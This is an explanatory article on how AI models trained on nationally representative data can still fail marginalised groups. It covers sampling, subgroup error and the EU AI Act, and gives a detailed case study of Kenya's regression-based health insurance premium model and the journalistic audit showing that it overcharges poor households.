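# Why AI models trained on nationally representative data can still fail marginalised communities

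## What a nationally representative dataset is and what it leaves open

A nationally representative dataset includes groups of people in about the same proportions as the national population. Statistical agencies build such datasets to estimate things like average income or the share of adults with diabetes, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also train models on them. Each training example pairs inputs, such as age, schooling or an X-ray image, with a label, which is the recorded answer the model learns to predict. Developers hope that a model trained on data that reflects the country's population will work for everyone in it.

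A model can have a low error over the whole population and still make more mistakes, or more harmful ones, for a marginalised community, meaning a group with less power, income or access to services than others. Such a group may be a majority, as the poor can be in a poor country. Researchers look for this gap by measuring subgroup performance, which is the accuracy or error rate within one group rather than across everyone.

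### Probability samples and survey weights

National surveys use probability sampling. Statisticians start from a list that represents the population, such as a register of addresses, and draw people from it at random, so that everyone on the list has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. In stratified sampling, they first divide the population into strata, for instance by region, age or ethnicity, and then draw at random within each one. This gives more precise estimates than a plain random draw, especially when the strata differ strongly from one another, according to *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, a review of what AI researchers mean by "representative" (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022).

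A proportional sample includes few people from a small group, so survey designers often oversample the group, giving its members a higher chance of selection, and correct for this afterwards with weights. A person's basic weight is one divided by their chance of selection. Suppose a country of one million people has a minority of 20,000, or 2%, and an agency interviews 500 people from the minority and 500 from everyone else. Each minority respondent then represents 40 people and each other respondent represents 1,960, so the weighted group sizes match the country's population. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a US study of suicide attempts that used a survey oversampling Black people, Hispanic people and adults aged 18 to 24.

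Agencies adjust the weights again for non-response. If young men answer less often, those who do answer count for more, which assumes that they resemble those who don't. Nobody can check that assumption for traits the agency never observed. People missing from the original list get no weight.

Survey weights correct proportions but add no information about anyone. They can also disadvantage a small group when a developer uses them in training. In the example above, the minority supplies half of the records but has only 2% of the influence on the model when the weights are applied.

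### A miniature of the country, or every kind of person

The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers in 1979 and 1980 on the many senses of "representative sample". Two of those senses lead to different datasets for machine learning. A nationally representative sample is a miniature of the country, in which every group has its national share. A sample can instead aim for coverage, which means including every relevant kind of person, in any proportions. A balanced dataset, in which the groups being compared appear in equal numbers, follows the second sense.

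AI researchers mostly use "representative" to mean coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read the 108 papers that introduced new datasets in a dedicated track of NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. About 61% of them appealed to coverage and 14% to the miniature, while 9% called their data representative without justification. The miniature also has a practical limit, because it can match only the characteristics someone chose. Three age bands, two sexes and nine racial categories make 54 cells, and splitting those by 50 states would make 2,700, many of them nearly empty.

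To compare the two ideas, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard used US Census Bureau survey data from 2018 on about 1.66 million working people. They trained linear regression models to predict the logarithm of a person's income from age, education, working hours, sex, race and a few other traits. They trained the models only on data from California, using the full training set of 156,532 people for one model and samples a fifth as large for the others. The miniature sample matched the state's shares of 54 groups defined by age, sex and race. They designed two other samples for coverage. The "density" sample favoured people with few close neighbours in the data, and the other used a determinantal point process, which picks sets of records that differ as much as possible from one another.

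The fairness comparison was between White people, who made up 62.2% of the California data, and Native Americans, who made up 0.9%. In the table below, the parity gap measures how much the distribution of predicted incomes depends on a person's group. The odds gap measures the same dependence among people with the same actual income. Lower is better in every column.

| Training data | Average squared error in California | Parity gap | Odds gap |
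|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 0.7912 | 0.2286 | 0.0016 |
| Miniature sample | 0.7915 | 0.2401 | 0.0017 |
| Coverage sample (density) | 0.8321 | 0.1637 | 0.0010 |
| Coverage sample (determinantal) | 0.7989 | 0.2144 | 0.0015 |

The density sample gave an average error about 5% higher than the miniature did, and a parity gap about a third smaller. Neither figure is an error rate for Native Americans, so the table does not show how much more accurate predictions for them became. The difference between the samples was clearer outside California. When Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard applied the California models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the density model outperformed the miniature model in 41 of the 50 places, and performance was 4% better on average. Models trained on Massachusetts data followed the same pattern, with the miniature model performing better inside the state and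 worse outside it.

A dataset that mirrors a population in miniature suits a model that will serve that same population, if the aim is a low average error. Coverage offers some protection for people and places unlike the majority. But density sampling helps a marginalised group only if its members sit in sparse regions of the data, so a group whose records look much like everyone else's gains nothing from it.

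### How an average hides a small group

A model might be right for 60% of a group that makes up 2% of the population and for 95% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy would be 0.02 × 60 + 0.98 × 95 = 94.3%. If the developers raised the small group's accuracy to 95%, overall accuracy would rise by 0.7 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for noise.

A proportional test set also makes it hard to estimate a model's accuracy for a small group. A test set of 1,000 people holds only 20 members of a 2% group. Suppose the model is right for 16 of the 20, an accuracy of 80%. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 9 points, so the 95% margin is about 17 points either way, and the true accuracy could be anywhere from the low sixties to the high nineties. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 250 members of the group, which at national proportions means a test set of more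 than 12,000 people.

*Representation in AI Evaluations* (Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023) concludes that random sampling suits opinion polls, which aim to describe a population, but often does not suit tests of AI systems. Its example is a filter for hate speech in Portuguese. A random sample of posts in Portuguese would be overwhelmingly Brazilian, so it would reveal little about how the filter works in Mozambique, Angola or Portugal. One word that is a slur in Brazil is the ordinary word for a queue in Portugal. A fair test needs more posts from communities whose speech is more varied, and these are not necessarily the largest communities.

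Small groups do not always have the highest error. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) predicted deaths among intensive-care patients from the clinical notes of a hospital where 70.8% of the patients were White. Hispanic patients, 3.4% of the total, had the lowest error of five ethnic groups. The "Other" category had the highest, and White patients fell in between. Smaller groups tended towards the extremes, partly because small samples vary more by chance, but a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that all five groups had the same error.

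### Why ordinary training favours the majority

Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation, searches for the model with the lowest average error over the training records. Each record counts the same, so each group counts in proportion to its size. If the majority makes up 98% of the records and the minority 2%, cutting the majority's error by one point lowers the average by 0.98 of a point, while cutting the minority's error by 40 points lowers it by only 0.8. If the two changes conflict, training favours the first. The same arithmetic applies to any model fitted this way to a national survey, including a model that sets health insurance premiums from Kenyan survey data.

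The changes need not conflict. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, separate three situations:

- The same rule is best for both groups. Being a minority in the data then does no harm, and the majority's records even help.
- The best rules differ, and the model is too simple to hold both, or the inputs do not allow it to tell when each applies. Training settles on the majority's rule.
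- The best rules differ, and the model is flexible enough to hold both. Training may find the minority's rule or may miss it, because it has few examples to learn from and little to gain by looking.

Large modern models mostly belong in the last situation. Their size removes one obstacle and leaves the shortage of examples.

### The three parts of a group's error

Chen and colleagues worked out how to split a group's error into parts with different causes, and Petersen and colleagues adapted the split for medicine. Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size from the same source and fitting a model to each. For a person in group g, let ŷ be the prediction of one such model, m the average prediction over all of them, y\* the best prediction anyone could make from the available inputs, and Y the true outcome. Then, averaging over training sets and over the people in the group:

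average of (ŷ − Y)² = average of (m − y\*)² + average of (ŷ − m)² + average of (y\* − Y)²

The first term on the right is the squared estimator bias, which measures how far the models are off in the same direction every time. ("Bias" here is a statistical term and does not mean prejudice.) The second is the estimator variance, which measures how much predictions vary depending on who happened to be in the training set. The third is the irreducible error, which even the best possible model would make with these inputs. Yes-or-no predictions need a more complicated formula with the same three parts.

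More data reduces the three parts of a model's error by very different amounts. Variance falls as records accumulate, and it falls fastest for the group that had the fewest. A larger share of records from the neglected group or a more flexible model can reduce estimator bias, but more of the same data hardly changes it if the model is rigid. In the California regressions, a training set five times as large lowered the average error only from 0.7915 to 0.7912. Irreducible error stays the same however many people are surveyed. Only better measurements or new variables reduce it, which is why Petersen and colleagues argue that closing a gap may take better data as well as more data.

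Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups differ in irreducible error, a model can have equal errors in both only if someone measures more about them or accepts predictions worse than the best available. This is why they are suspicious of methods that force error rates to be equal. Such methods often make predictions worse for the better-served group, which is hard to defend in medicine.

Chen and colleagues used the Adult dataset, which holds 32,561 records from a 1994 US national survey, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained random forests, models that combine many decision trees, on samples of increasing size and compared false negative rates, the share of true high earners whom the model classifies as low earners. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap between women and men by 40%. According to the fitted curves, however,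 even unlimited data from the same source would leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and about 8 points in false positive rates. In another task, predicting ratings from the text of book reviews, the error was larger for female authors (0.358 against 0.224), but the projections suggested that more reviews of books by women could remove the difference completely. A developer would have to test which of these situations applies, because the national shares in the dataset do not show it.

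### How error falls as a group's sample grows

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, put a group's error in terms of two sample sizes, the group's own (n_g) and the total (n):

error of group g ≈ σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ

The first term is the part of the error that shrinks only with more records from the group itself, while the second shrinks with more records from anyone. The constant δ is the error that would remain even with unlimited data. The constants σ, τ and δ differ by group, and the exponents p and q determine how quickly the benefit of adding records diminishes.

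As a hypothetical example, suppose σ² = 2, τ² = 1, p = q = 0.5 and δ = 0.05 for both groups, and a national sample of 10,000 includes 200 records from the minority. The minority's error is 2/√200 + 1/√10,000 + 0.05 = 0.141 + 0.010 + 0.05, or about 20%. The majority, with 9,800 records, has an error of about 8%. Doubling the survey to 20,000 people, with 400 from the minority, lowers the minority's error to about 15.7%. Keeping the survey at 10,000 but replacing 200 majority records with 200 more from the minority lowers it to 16%, nearly the same gain without adding interviews, and raises the majority's error by only about 0.02 percentage points. Because δ is 0.05 for both groups, neither group's error can fall below 5%, however large the survey.

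The formula also implies that, when groups differ only in size, the allocation that minimises the average error over the whole population gives small groups more than their national share. With the numbers above, the best share for the 2% minority is about 7%. If the formula holds, a strictly proportional sample is therefore not the best choice even for someone who cares only about the national average.

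Rolf and colleagues fitted this scaling law to five datasets and found that it held roughly. The curves followed the broad trends, but the exponents often differed between groups and the estimates were unstable. In a collection of skin lesion images, pictures from patients under 55 barely improved the accuracy of a cancer classifier on patients aged 55 and over. The older group's exponent was 0.20. At that rate, doubling the number of images from older patients removes about 13% of the error for that group, and halving the error takes 32 times as many images.

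A cheaper remedy is reweighting, which makes some people's records count for more during training but adds no new people to the dataset. Rolf and colleagues found that it helped most when a group was very scarce in the training set, and that it never matched a well-allocated dataset. For two of the non-image datasets it changed little, and for a third it increased the error.

### Equal accuracy and equitable decisions

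Even if a developer solves these problems and the model is equally accurate for everyone, the decisions based on it can still be inequitable, as the income experiment shows. The random forest's error rate was about 8.5 percentage points lower for women than for men, yet it missed 44.8% of the women who earned more than $50,000, compared with 38.8% of the men who did. The margins of error on those two figures overlap, but the gap was large among executives and managers, where the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. Few women in the data earned that much, so a model that classifies most women as low earners is usually right. An employer who used it to estimate candidates' market value would still undervalue the women who had done well.

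The number of false negatives depends on the threshold, the score above which a model's output counts as a yes. Lowering it catches more true cases but produces more false alarms. The right threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does and who bears it. A missed cancer, for example, is a very different burden from an unnecessary follow-up scan. If a model's scores mean the same thing in two groups, its false negative and false positive rates cannot both be equal across those groups unless its predictions are perfect or the outcome is equally common in both. Someone has to choose between these standards even if the sample improves.

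Labels can also undo the benefit of a good sample. Many are assigned by people, called annotators. Others are proxies, which measure one thing in place of another, such as the cost of a patient's care in place of the patient's need for it. Petersen and colleagues distinguish purely random labelling errors, which slow learning and make a model look worse than it is, from label bias, where labels are systematically wrong for one group. With label bias, the model learns the wrong rule for that group, and testing won't reveal the problem if the test labels contain the same errors. Representation also depends on who the annotators are and how a project combines their answers. Even if the annotators are a perfect cross-section of the country, a project that keeps only the majority vote can lose the answers of smaller groups.

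Finally, people act on the output. When a system has a human in the loop, a person reviews the model's output, corrects it, or makes the final decision after seeing it, as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires for some systems. That person may catch the model's errors for a marginalised group or add to them, and the training data does not determine which.

### The case for representative data, and who requires it

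Representative data is still important. The usual alternative to a careful national sample is whatever data is easiest to get. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a review of the patient groups used to train US clinical AI models. In that review, 71% of the studies drew on at least one of three states (California, Massachusetts and New York), and 34 states contributed no patients at all. A probability sample guards against gaps of that kind. It also gives national estimates with a known margin of error and shows how large each group is, which researchers need to know before they oversample. And collecting data, unlike forcing error rates to be equal, can help one group without hurting another. Chen and colleagues and Rolf and colleagues both recommend more deliberate data collection, though not in strict national proportions.

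The European Union's AI Act requires the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors", according to the European Commission's *Article 10* page. The data must also be as complete as possible for the system's purpose, have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, and reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of that use. Developers must examine the data for possible biases, take measures against them and identify gaps. A recital of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, extends the demand for representative and accurate data to the labels.

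Under Article 10 of the Act, a system for one city's hospitals needs data that fit those hospitals' patients, and a dataset that perfectly represents the whole country might not meet this requirement. The Act sets no minimum number of records per group, and Article 10 does not require equal accuracy across groups.

The article also does not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The regulation kept the requirement of representativeness but moved the permission to process sensitive personal data, such as health or ethnicity, to detect and correct bias from Article 10 to a new Article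 4a. The new article extends this permission beyond the developers of high-risk systems to the users of those systems and to other AI systems. The technical standards that might define "sufficiently" concretely are late. According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management.

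The disability rights scholar Philippa Duell-Piening objected to the wider permission the same month. *The Limits of Representation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) challenges three assumptions behind it: that more data on disability can correct AI bias, that such data can be kept safe, and that collecting them is compatible with human rights. Disability depends on how an impairment interacts with a person's surroundings, so it fits poorly into the fixed categories a dataset needs. Groups of disabled people are small and their members differ widely, and a model may treat them as outliers even when the data include them. Rare records are also the easiest to trace back to a person, and many disabled people have good reasons not to disclose their disability. Duell-Piening argues that if the data cannot correct the bias, it becomes hard to call the intrusion of collecting them necessary.

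The scaling formula supports the first part of this argument. When a group consists of many small, dissimilar subgroups, n_g stays tiny for each one, and the term that depends on it stays large. But Duell-Piening's article offers no measurements and deals mostly with correcting bias, whereas Article 4a also covers detecting it. Without any records of disabled people, nobody can find out that a system fails them. Article 4a also addresses some of the worries about privacy. Developers may use sensitive data only where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. Bias is still hard to detect in groups this small, though. A test set that includes twenty people with a given impairment leaves the same margin of 17 points either way, and Duell-Piening objects to collecting enough records to narrow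 it.

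## Health insurance premiums in Kenya, set by a model trained on a national survey

Kenya's Social Health Authority has run the country's public health insurance since October 2024. Employers deduct 2.75% of a salaried worker's gross pay. But about 83% of Kenyan workers work informally, for instance as hawkers or day labourers, and have no payslips. Their households also owe 2.75% of their income, which the authority estimates using a regression model trained on a national household survey. In May 2026 journalists published an audit based on a reconstruction of the model. The reconstructed model overestimated the resources of most of the poorest households and underestimated those of most of the richest.

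Flaws in the survey, which was meant to represent the whole country, explain only part of the problem. Even with a perfect sample, linear regression would set the poorest households' premiums too high on average.

### How the authority estimates income

The method, called proxy means testing, dates from the mid-1990s, when Margaret Grosh, an economist at the World Bank, and a colleague wanted a way to identify poor families in countries where few people had reliable income or tax records. Statisticians first survey a sample of households in detail, recording each one's consumption (the total value of what it uses) along with facts that are easy to observe, such as the material of the roof. They fit a model that predicts consumption from those facts. Officials can then ask other households a short list of questions and use the model to estimate their consumption. The model predicts consumption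 instead of income because people report what they spend more accurately than what they earn, according to the methodology that the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports published with the audit. Kenya uses such a model to set health insurance premiums, while governments elsewhere, including those of Egypt, Indonesia and Rwanda, have mostly used them to decide who receives aid.

The Kenyan model's training data come from the 2021 Kenya Continuous Household Survey, a representative survey of about 17,000 households. The model has 43 variables, which cover the members of the household, the building they live in and the things they own. For a household whose answers are x₁, x₂ and so on, the formula is:

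ln(consumption per person) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … 

The logarithm keeps a few very rich households from dominating the fit. Ordinary least squares then finds the weights b that minimise the average squared error. Urban and rural households have separate sets of weights, so the number of rooms, for example, can count for more in town. The authority charges 2.75% of estimated household income, with a minimum of 300 shillings (about $2.30) a month. Households with estimated incomes below about 10,900 shillings a month pay the minimum.

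*SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026), the main article from Africa Uncensored, the Kenyan outlet that took part in the audit, gives the illustrative example of a family of four on a small farm in Murang'a County. The model predicted that they earned 18,500 shillings a month, when their actual income was 11,000. Owning their home raised the estimate by 3,287 shillings, having a phone by 2,970 and having electricity by 2,139, while their iron roof lowered it by 1,710. The model had no information about that year's poor harvest. At 2.75% of income, their monthly premium would be 509 shillings instead of 303.

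### How the journalists rebuilt and tested the model

The government published a formula in March 2024 but did not disclose its variables. Africa Uncensored requested them in August 2025, and the authority answered that November, after Kenya's ombudsman ordered it to. It confirmed which survey the model was trained on and disclosed the variables and the form of the regression, but not the weights. Africa Uncensored, Lighthouse Reports and The Guardian then obtained the survey data from the Kenya National Bureau of Statistics. They fitted the urban and rural regressions to 80% of the households and compared predicted with recorded consumption for the other 20%. Academics at the University of Kent, Georgetown University and Delft University of Technology reviewed the replication, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026).

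R-squared, the share of the variation in log consumption that a model accounts for, was 0.66 for urban households and 0.46 for rural ones. A perfect model would score 1, and one that predicted average log consumption for every household would score 0. The Kenyan values are typical for a proxy means test.

The model's errors were largest for the poorest and wealthiest households. It overpredicted consumption for 80% of the poorest and was right for 16%, while it underpredicted consumption for more than 60% of the wealthiest. The journalists also measured the false negative rate, which aid specialists call the exclusion error. Among the poorest 40% of households, roughly those below the official poverty line, the model placed 39% above that group. Among the poorest quarter, it placed more than half too high. These error rates are not unusually high for a proxy means test. A report for AusAid,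 then Australia's aid agency, found that such tests in four countries missed between 44% and 71% of poor households.

The model is worst at recognising poor households that have something usually associated with money. It is more likely to miss poor households that have electricity or whose head finished secondary school. It also misses poor families in better-off counties more often than equally poor families in disadvantaged ones. Households made up mostly of women are less often poor than those made up mostly of men, but the model misses more of the poor ones. The journalists ran another regression on poor households to separate these influences, using all the model's variables and each household's consumption to predict whether the model would miss that household.

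Two households in the survey illustrate the pattern. An elderly farmer and his wife in Murang'a County sometimes skip meals for lack of food, but they have a covered toilet and a radio, and he completed a year of vocational school. The model would charge them more than 2.5 times the correct premium. A young farmhand in Meru County walks four kilometres to work and eats less than she would like, but she has electricity, wooden walls and a high school education. The model put her income at nearly twice its true level. Schooling may be a fair sign of lifetime earning potential, but people have to pay the premium from what they earn now.

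The real model could behave differently from the reconstruction, because the authority may clean the data, fill in missing answers or adjust the predictions in ways it has not disclosed. The journalists tested the model on survey answers, whereas people who register fill in an online form and may misreport what they own. The authority told the journalists that it tries to avoid this by taking values from government databases. The audit did not compare the model with other ways of identifying the poor, so it cannot show that any of them would do better.

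As an outside check, the journalists noted that their R-squared values were similar to those in a working paper on a means test built from the same survey. At least one researcher who wrote that paper had helped to develop the authority's system. Ng'ang'a and Khaoya's *Social protection in Kenya* (2025) fits this description. They withdrew it in May 2026, which weakens the check if it is the paper the journalists meant. The other evidence for the replication, the disclosed formula and the survey, does not depend on the paper.

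### Why regression overcharges the poorest

The pattern follows from the arithmetic of least squares. Let y be the logarithm of a rural household's true consumption, ȳ the rural average of y, and ŷ the model's prediction. Least squares leaves errors that have no correlation with the predictions, because any remaining correlation would mean that other weights could do better. Three steps follow:

- The covariance of ŷ and y equals the variance of ŷ.
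- R-squared is the variance of ŷ divided by the variance of y.
- The slope of the line that relates predictions to true values is their covariance divided by the variance of y, which is R-squared again.

So, for households with true log consumption y:

average ŷ = ȳ + R² × (y − ȳ)

This is exact if true and predicted log consumption follow a joint bell curve; otherwise it is the best straight-line approximation. Statisticians call the effect shrinkage toward the mean. In rural Kenya, where the R-squared is 0.46, a household's predicted log consumption is on average less than half as far from the mean as its true log consumption.

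Suppose average rural consumption, averaged in logarithms, is 5,000 shillings per person a month. A family that consumes half as much is 0.69 below the mean on the log scale. The average prediction for such families is only 0.46 × 0.69 = 0.32 below the mean, which corresponds to about 3,635 shillings, or 73% of the mean. The table applies the 2.75% rate to families of five, treating consumption as income.

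| True consumption per person | Typical prediction | Correct premium | Premium charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 3,635 | 344 | 500 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 688 | 688 |
| 10,000 | 6,878 | 1,375 | 946 |

The poorer family pays 45% too much and the richer one 31% too little. The official rural poverty line in 2021 was 3,947 shillings. In this example, the typical prediction falls below that line only for households that actually consume less than about 2,990 shillings. Households that consume between 2,990 and 3,947 shillings are poor, but the model is more likely than not to classify them as non-poor.

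The same reasoning can be used to roughly check the audit. If log consumption follows a bell curve, a model with an R-squared of 0.46 should miss about 37% of the poor when the poorest 40% count as poor, and about 57% when only the poorest quarter do. The journalists found 39% and "more than half". Shrinkage alone can therefore produce errors of about this size, even if the sample has no flaws.

Surveying every household in Kenya would remove sampling error from the model's weights, but it would hardly change R-squared, which depends on how closely roofs, radios and schooling track what people consume. A survey of 17,000 households is already large for 43 variables. Two families with very different incomes can give identical answers, and the model must make the same prediction for both. Most of the remaining error is therefore irreducible with these inputs, although a more flexible model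 might find patterns that a linear one misses. Reducing it further would require information that distinguishes such families, such as recent harvests or days of paid work. Lenders have a similar problem with people whose credit records contain little information.

A common check, which groups households by the model's predictions, would not reveal the bias. Among households for which the model predicts 3,635 shillings, true consumption is typically 3,635 as well, so a developer would conclude that the model is right on average. The overcharging appears only when someone groups households by true consumption, which the authority doesn't know for the people it assesses.

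The authority could undo the shrinkage by dividing each prediction's distance from the mean by 0.46. This would make the rural predictions right on average at every level of true consumption, but the average squared error would rise from 54% of the variance in log consumption to 117%. Predicting the average for every household would be more accurate, with an error of 100%.

### The same pattern in satellite maps of poverty

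Shrinkage also affects whole regions. In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) studied models that predict an area's wealth from satellite images. Governments and aid agencies use these models where surveys are missing. The study combined images with survey data from ten countries, including Kenya. In each country, the researchers trained a linear model on 75% of the regions and predicted average wealth in the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits.

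Towns were richer than the countryside on average in all ten countries, and the models generally underestimated urban wealth and overestimated rural wealth. Aiken and colleagues then simulated a programme that sends aid to the 20% of regions with the lowest predicted wealth. In eight countries, including Kenya, rural areas tended to receive 1 to 5 percentage points less than they would under a programme that used the survey data.

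In the United States and the Philippines, rural areas instead received 2 to 3 points too much. Wealth was less closely tied to urbanisation there, and the models missed poor people in built-up areas that looked prosperous from above. The premium model similarly misses poor Kenyan households with electricity, because most people with electricity are better off.

National accuracy also overstated how well the models predicted wealth within urban or rural areas, because much of what they had learned was how to distinguish urban areas from rural ones. The rank correlation between predicted and true wealth was between 0.71 and 0.83 across each country as a whole, but fell to between 0.51 and 0.74 among urban regions and between 0.40 and 0.82 among rural ones.

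One remedy was to add a constant to the predictions for each type of area, so that the urban and rural averages matched those in the training data. This often brought the simulated aid closer to the right allocation, but it could make the allocation worse where the main problem was missing the urban poor. It also required reliable information on which regions were urban. When Aiken and colleagues predicted this from satellite data too, most of the benefit disappeared.

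Kenya's premium model already includes a correction of this kind, because its separate regressions match the urban and rural averages in the training data. But shrinkage remains within each group. The model pulls its estimate for a poor farming family toward the average rural household, and its estimate for a poor family in a Nairobi settlement toward the average urban household, which is richer than the average rural one.

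### The authority's defence

The authority answered the audit in a statement on 6 May 2026. It said it had developed the tool from "nationally representative household data" and aimed to minimise two errors: missing households that cannot afford to contribute, and subsidising those that can. People Daily's *SHA defends AI means testing system after exposé* (2026) quotes this passage. The authority added that universities, research institutions and development partners had helped design the tool, and that Colombia and Indonesia use similar ones.

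The statement's main argument was a comparison with the old National Hospital Insurance Fund, which charged informal workers a flat 500 shillings a month. An informal worker earning 10,000 shillings a month paid 5% of it, while someone earning a million paid 1,700 shillings, or 0.17%. Everyone above the minimum now pays the same rate, and 54% of formally employed contributors pay less than before, according to the fullest account of the statement, in Nairobi Leo.

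The authority also released figures showing that it assesses 92% of informal households for premiums of 850 shillings a month or less (Nyambura, 2026, *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*). The last column of the table shows the household income at which a 2.75% charge would produce each premium.

| Monthly premium (shillings) | Share of informal households | Corresponding monthly income |
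|---|---|---|
| 300–500 | 45% | up to 18,200 |
| 501–850 | 47% | 18,200–30,900 |
| 1,001–3,499 | 7.1% | 36,400–127,200 |
| above 3,500 | 0.4% | above 127,300 |

We cannot tell from these shares whether the premiums are right. If the authority charged every household 600 shillings, rich or poor, all of them would pay less than 850. The new premiums also compare less well with the old flat fee of 500 shillings than the statement implies. A household with an income of 10,000 shillings a month gains if the model assesses it correctly, because it pays the 300-shilling minimum, or 3% of its income. If the model places it in the second band, it pays between 5% and 8.5%. At least 54% of the assessed households owe more than the old fee, and informal workers could choose whether to join the old scheme. The fairest part of the reform is the charge on high salaries, which needs no model because the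 authority can read salaries from payslips.

The authority described several protections for people whom the model gets wrong. One is to group households with similar incomes into bands and charge the lowest rate in each band, which should offset some overestimation. The audit did not capture this step, so actual bills may be lower than the audit's predictions. The size of the discount is unclear. Many people report a premium of 650 shillings, which is near the middle of the published 501–850 band, so either the bands used for charging are narrower than the published ones or the lowest rate does not always apply.

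The government also pays the full contribution for the poorest households, which the authority identifies using data from the State Department for Social Protection (Bosire, *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*). Reports in March 2026 put spending on this at 3.56 billion shillings in the financial year, according to *Government to pay SHA for Kenyans who can't afford* (2026), a page by Mzalendo, a group that monitors Kenya's parliament. That would cover the minimum premium for just under a million households for a year. The Ministry of Health had promised guidelines for the subsidies by 28 April 2025, but Mzalendo found no public record of them more than a year later.

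Other households can pay the premium in instalments. According to The Eastleigh Voice's *Kenyans concerned over SHA premiums, confusion on dependents*, the plan works like an interest-free loan, so it spreads the cost without reducing it.

The Institute of Public Finance's *Healthier Debate Needed* (January 2025) concluded that abandoning prediction and charging everyone the same low premium would avoid the problems of means testing but require a great deal of public money. The institute thought some targeting would be inevitable at first, and argued that improving it would be costly and require a professional agency free from political control.

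### Poverty pockets and the revised model

IDinsight, a consultancy the authority hired to evaluate the model, had criticised the training data before the launch. In a report that the journalists obtained, it wrote that the survey included too many middle-income households and "very few data points from poverty pockets". It also considered the data out of date, because it said they were collected in 2020 and Kenya had been through several economic shocks since then.

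The authority's description of the data and IDinsight's criticism are partly compatible. A survey can match national proportions and still include only a few families from any small, very poor area. But if it included too many middle-income households, it would not match those proportions unless survey weights corrected the imbalance. The journalists trained and tested their model on households from the same survey, so a shortage of data from very poor areas cannot explain the errors they measured. If families in those areas differ from the rest of the country, the errors there could be larger than the audit shows.

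IDinsight surveyed more than 2,000 households in poor areas of 20 counties over three weeks and proposed a model with a different design. It first sorts households into low, middle and high incomes, then uses a separate model within each group to choose a narrower income band. Fixed rules correct some of the results. For example, if the head of the household is retired or not working, the household moves to the band for incomes of 5,000 to 10,000 shillings.

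IDinsight's *Improving equity in AI for estimating household incomes*, a project page that does not name Kenya but matches this work, reports that the revised system placed low-income households in the correct income group 95% of the time. But when the journalists tested the revised model on households from the 2021 survey, it chose the correct final band for only 47%. The original regression was correct for 54% when its estimates were sorted into the same bands. Both models overestimated the earnings of nearly half of the low-income households.

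The two results measure different things. IDinsight counted a household as correct if it was placed in the right one of three broad groups, while the journalists required the right narrow band. IDinsight's figure includes the effect of the automatic corrections and an appeals process. Every household in its validation data had a low income, so a model that labelled everyone in Kenya as low-income would score 100% on that test. The 95% therefore cannot measure how many better-off households would pay too little. The journalists' test had the opposite weakness, because it used the old survey, which IDinsight had criticised for including so few of the people the revision was meant to help.

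IDinsight was more cautious in its report to the government, according to Africa Uncensored. It estimated a 7% improvement in predictions for low-income households but did not guarantee an overall improvement, and it wrote that it could not give accuracy figures without current, nationally representative data. It later told the journalists that continuously improving the model's overall performance was outside the scope of its work, according to a later version of the story in The Elephant. On the eve of the launch, allAfrica reported that the National Assembly's health committee had questioned the tool's accuracy after learning that the pilot covered only 2,000 people in eight counties.

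Nobody outside the government knows which version is in use. IDinsight delivered its code in September 2024, but in November 2025 the authority described the original regression to the journalists. In a May 2026 statement, the authority mentioned technical input from outside experts and said some of the questions the journalists had highlighted were for future modelling and did not affect current premiums.

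### Whom to misclassify, and who can correct it

With an R-squared of 0.46 or 0.66, any cutoff between poor and non-poor will misclassify many households, but the designers can influence which ones. David Khaoya, who co-wrote the withdrawn paper, worked on the tool in 2023 as a health economist at Palladium, a consultancy advising the Ministry of Health. He told Africa Uncensored that the government chose to assess richer households correctly, even if that meant overcharging poor ones. He argued that rich people misclassified as poor will never ask to pay more, whereas poor people misclassified as rich can appeal.

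The argument is reasonable if appeals work, because then only one of the two errors is permanent. But the two errors do not do equal harm. *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries* (2024) proposes judging proxy means tests by a measure that gives errors more weight the poorer the household. In its two case studies, biased data led to substantial underestimates of the welfare lost through errors, and some groups suffered more than others. The government also had a financial motive. An engineer who helped build the model said the government had asked whether it could bring in more money.

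The appeals process leaves it to the people the model overcharged to get their premiums corrected. They have to realise that the premium is wrong, find the appeals page and often wait for an answer while they need care. Florence Atieno, who lives in a poor neighbourhood of Nairobi, struggled to pay while she was pregnant and used the automated appeal line, which rejected her appeal without giving a reason. The authority has promised clearer decisions and shorter reviews, but the accounts of its statement include no figures on how many people appeal or how many succeed.

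A review also needs information the model did not have, because rechecking a family's truthful answers will produce the same premium. Someone would have to look at the family's actual earnings, but the authority adopted the model because most informal workers have no record of what they earn.

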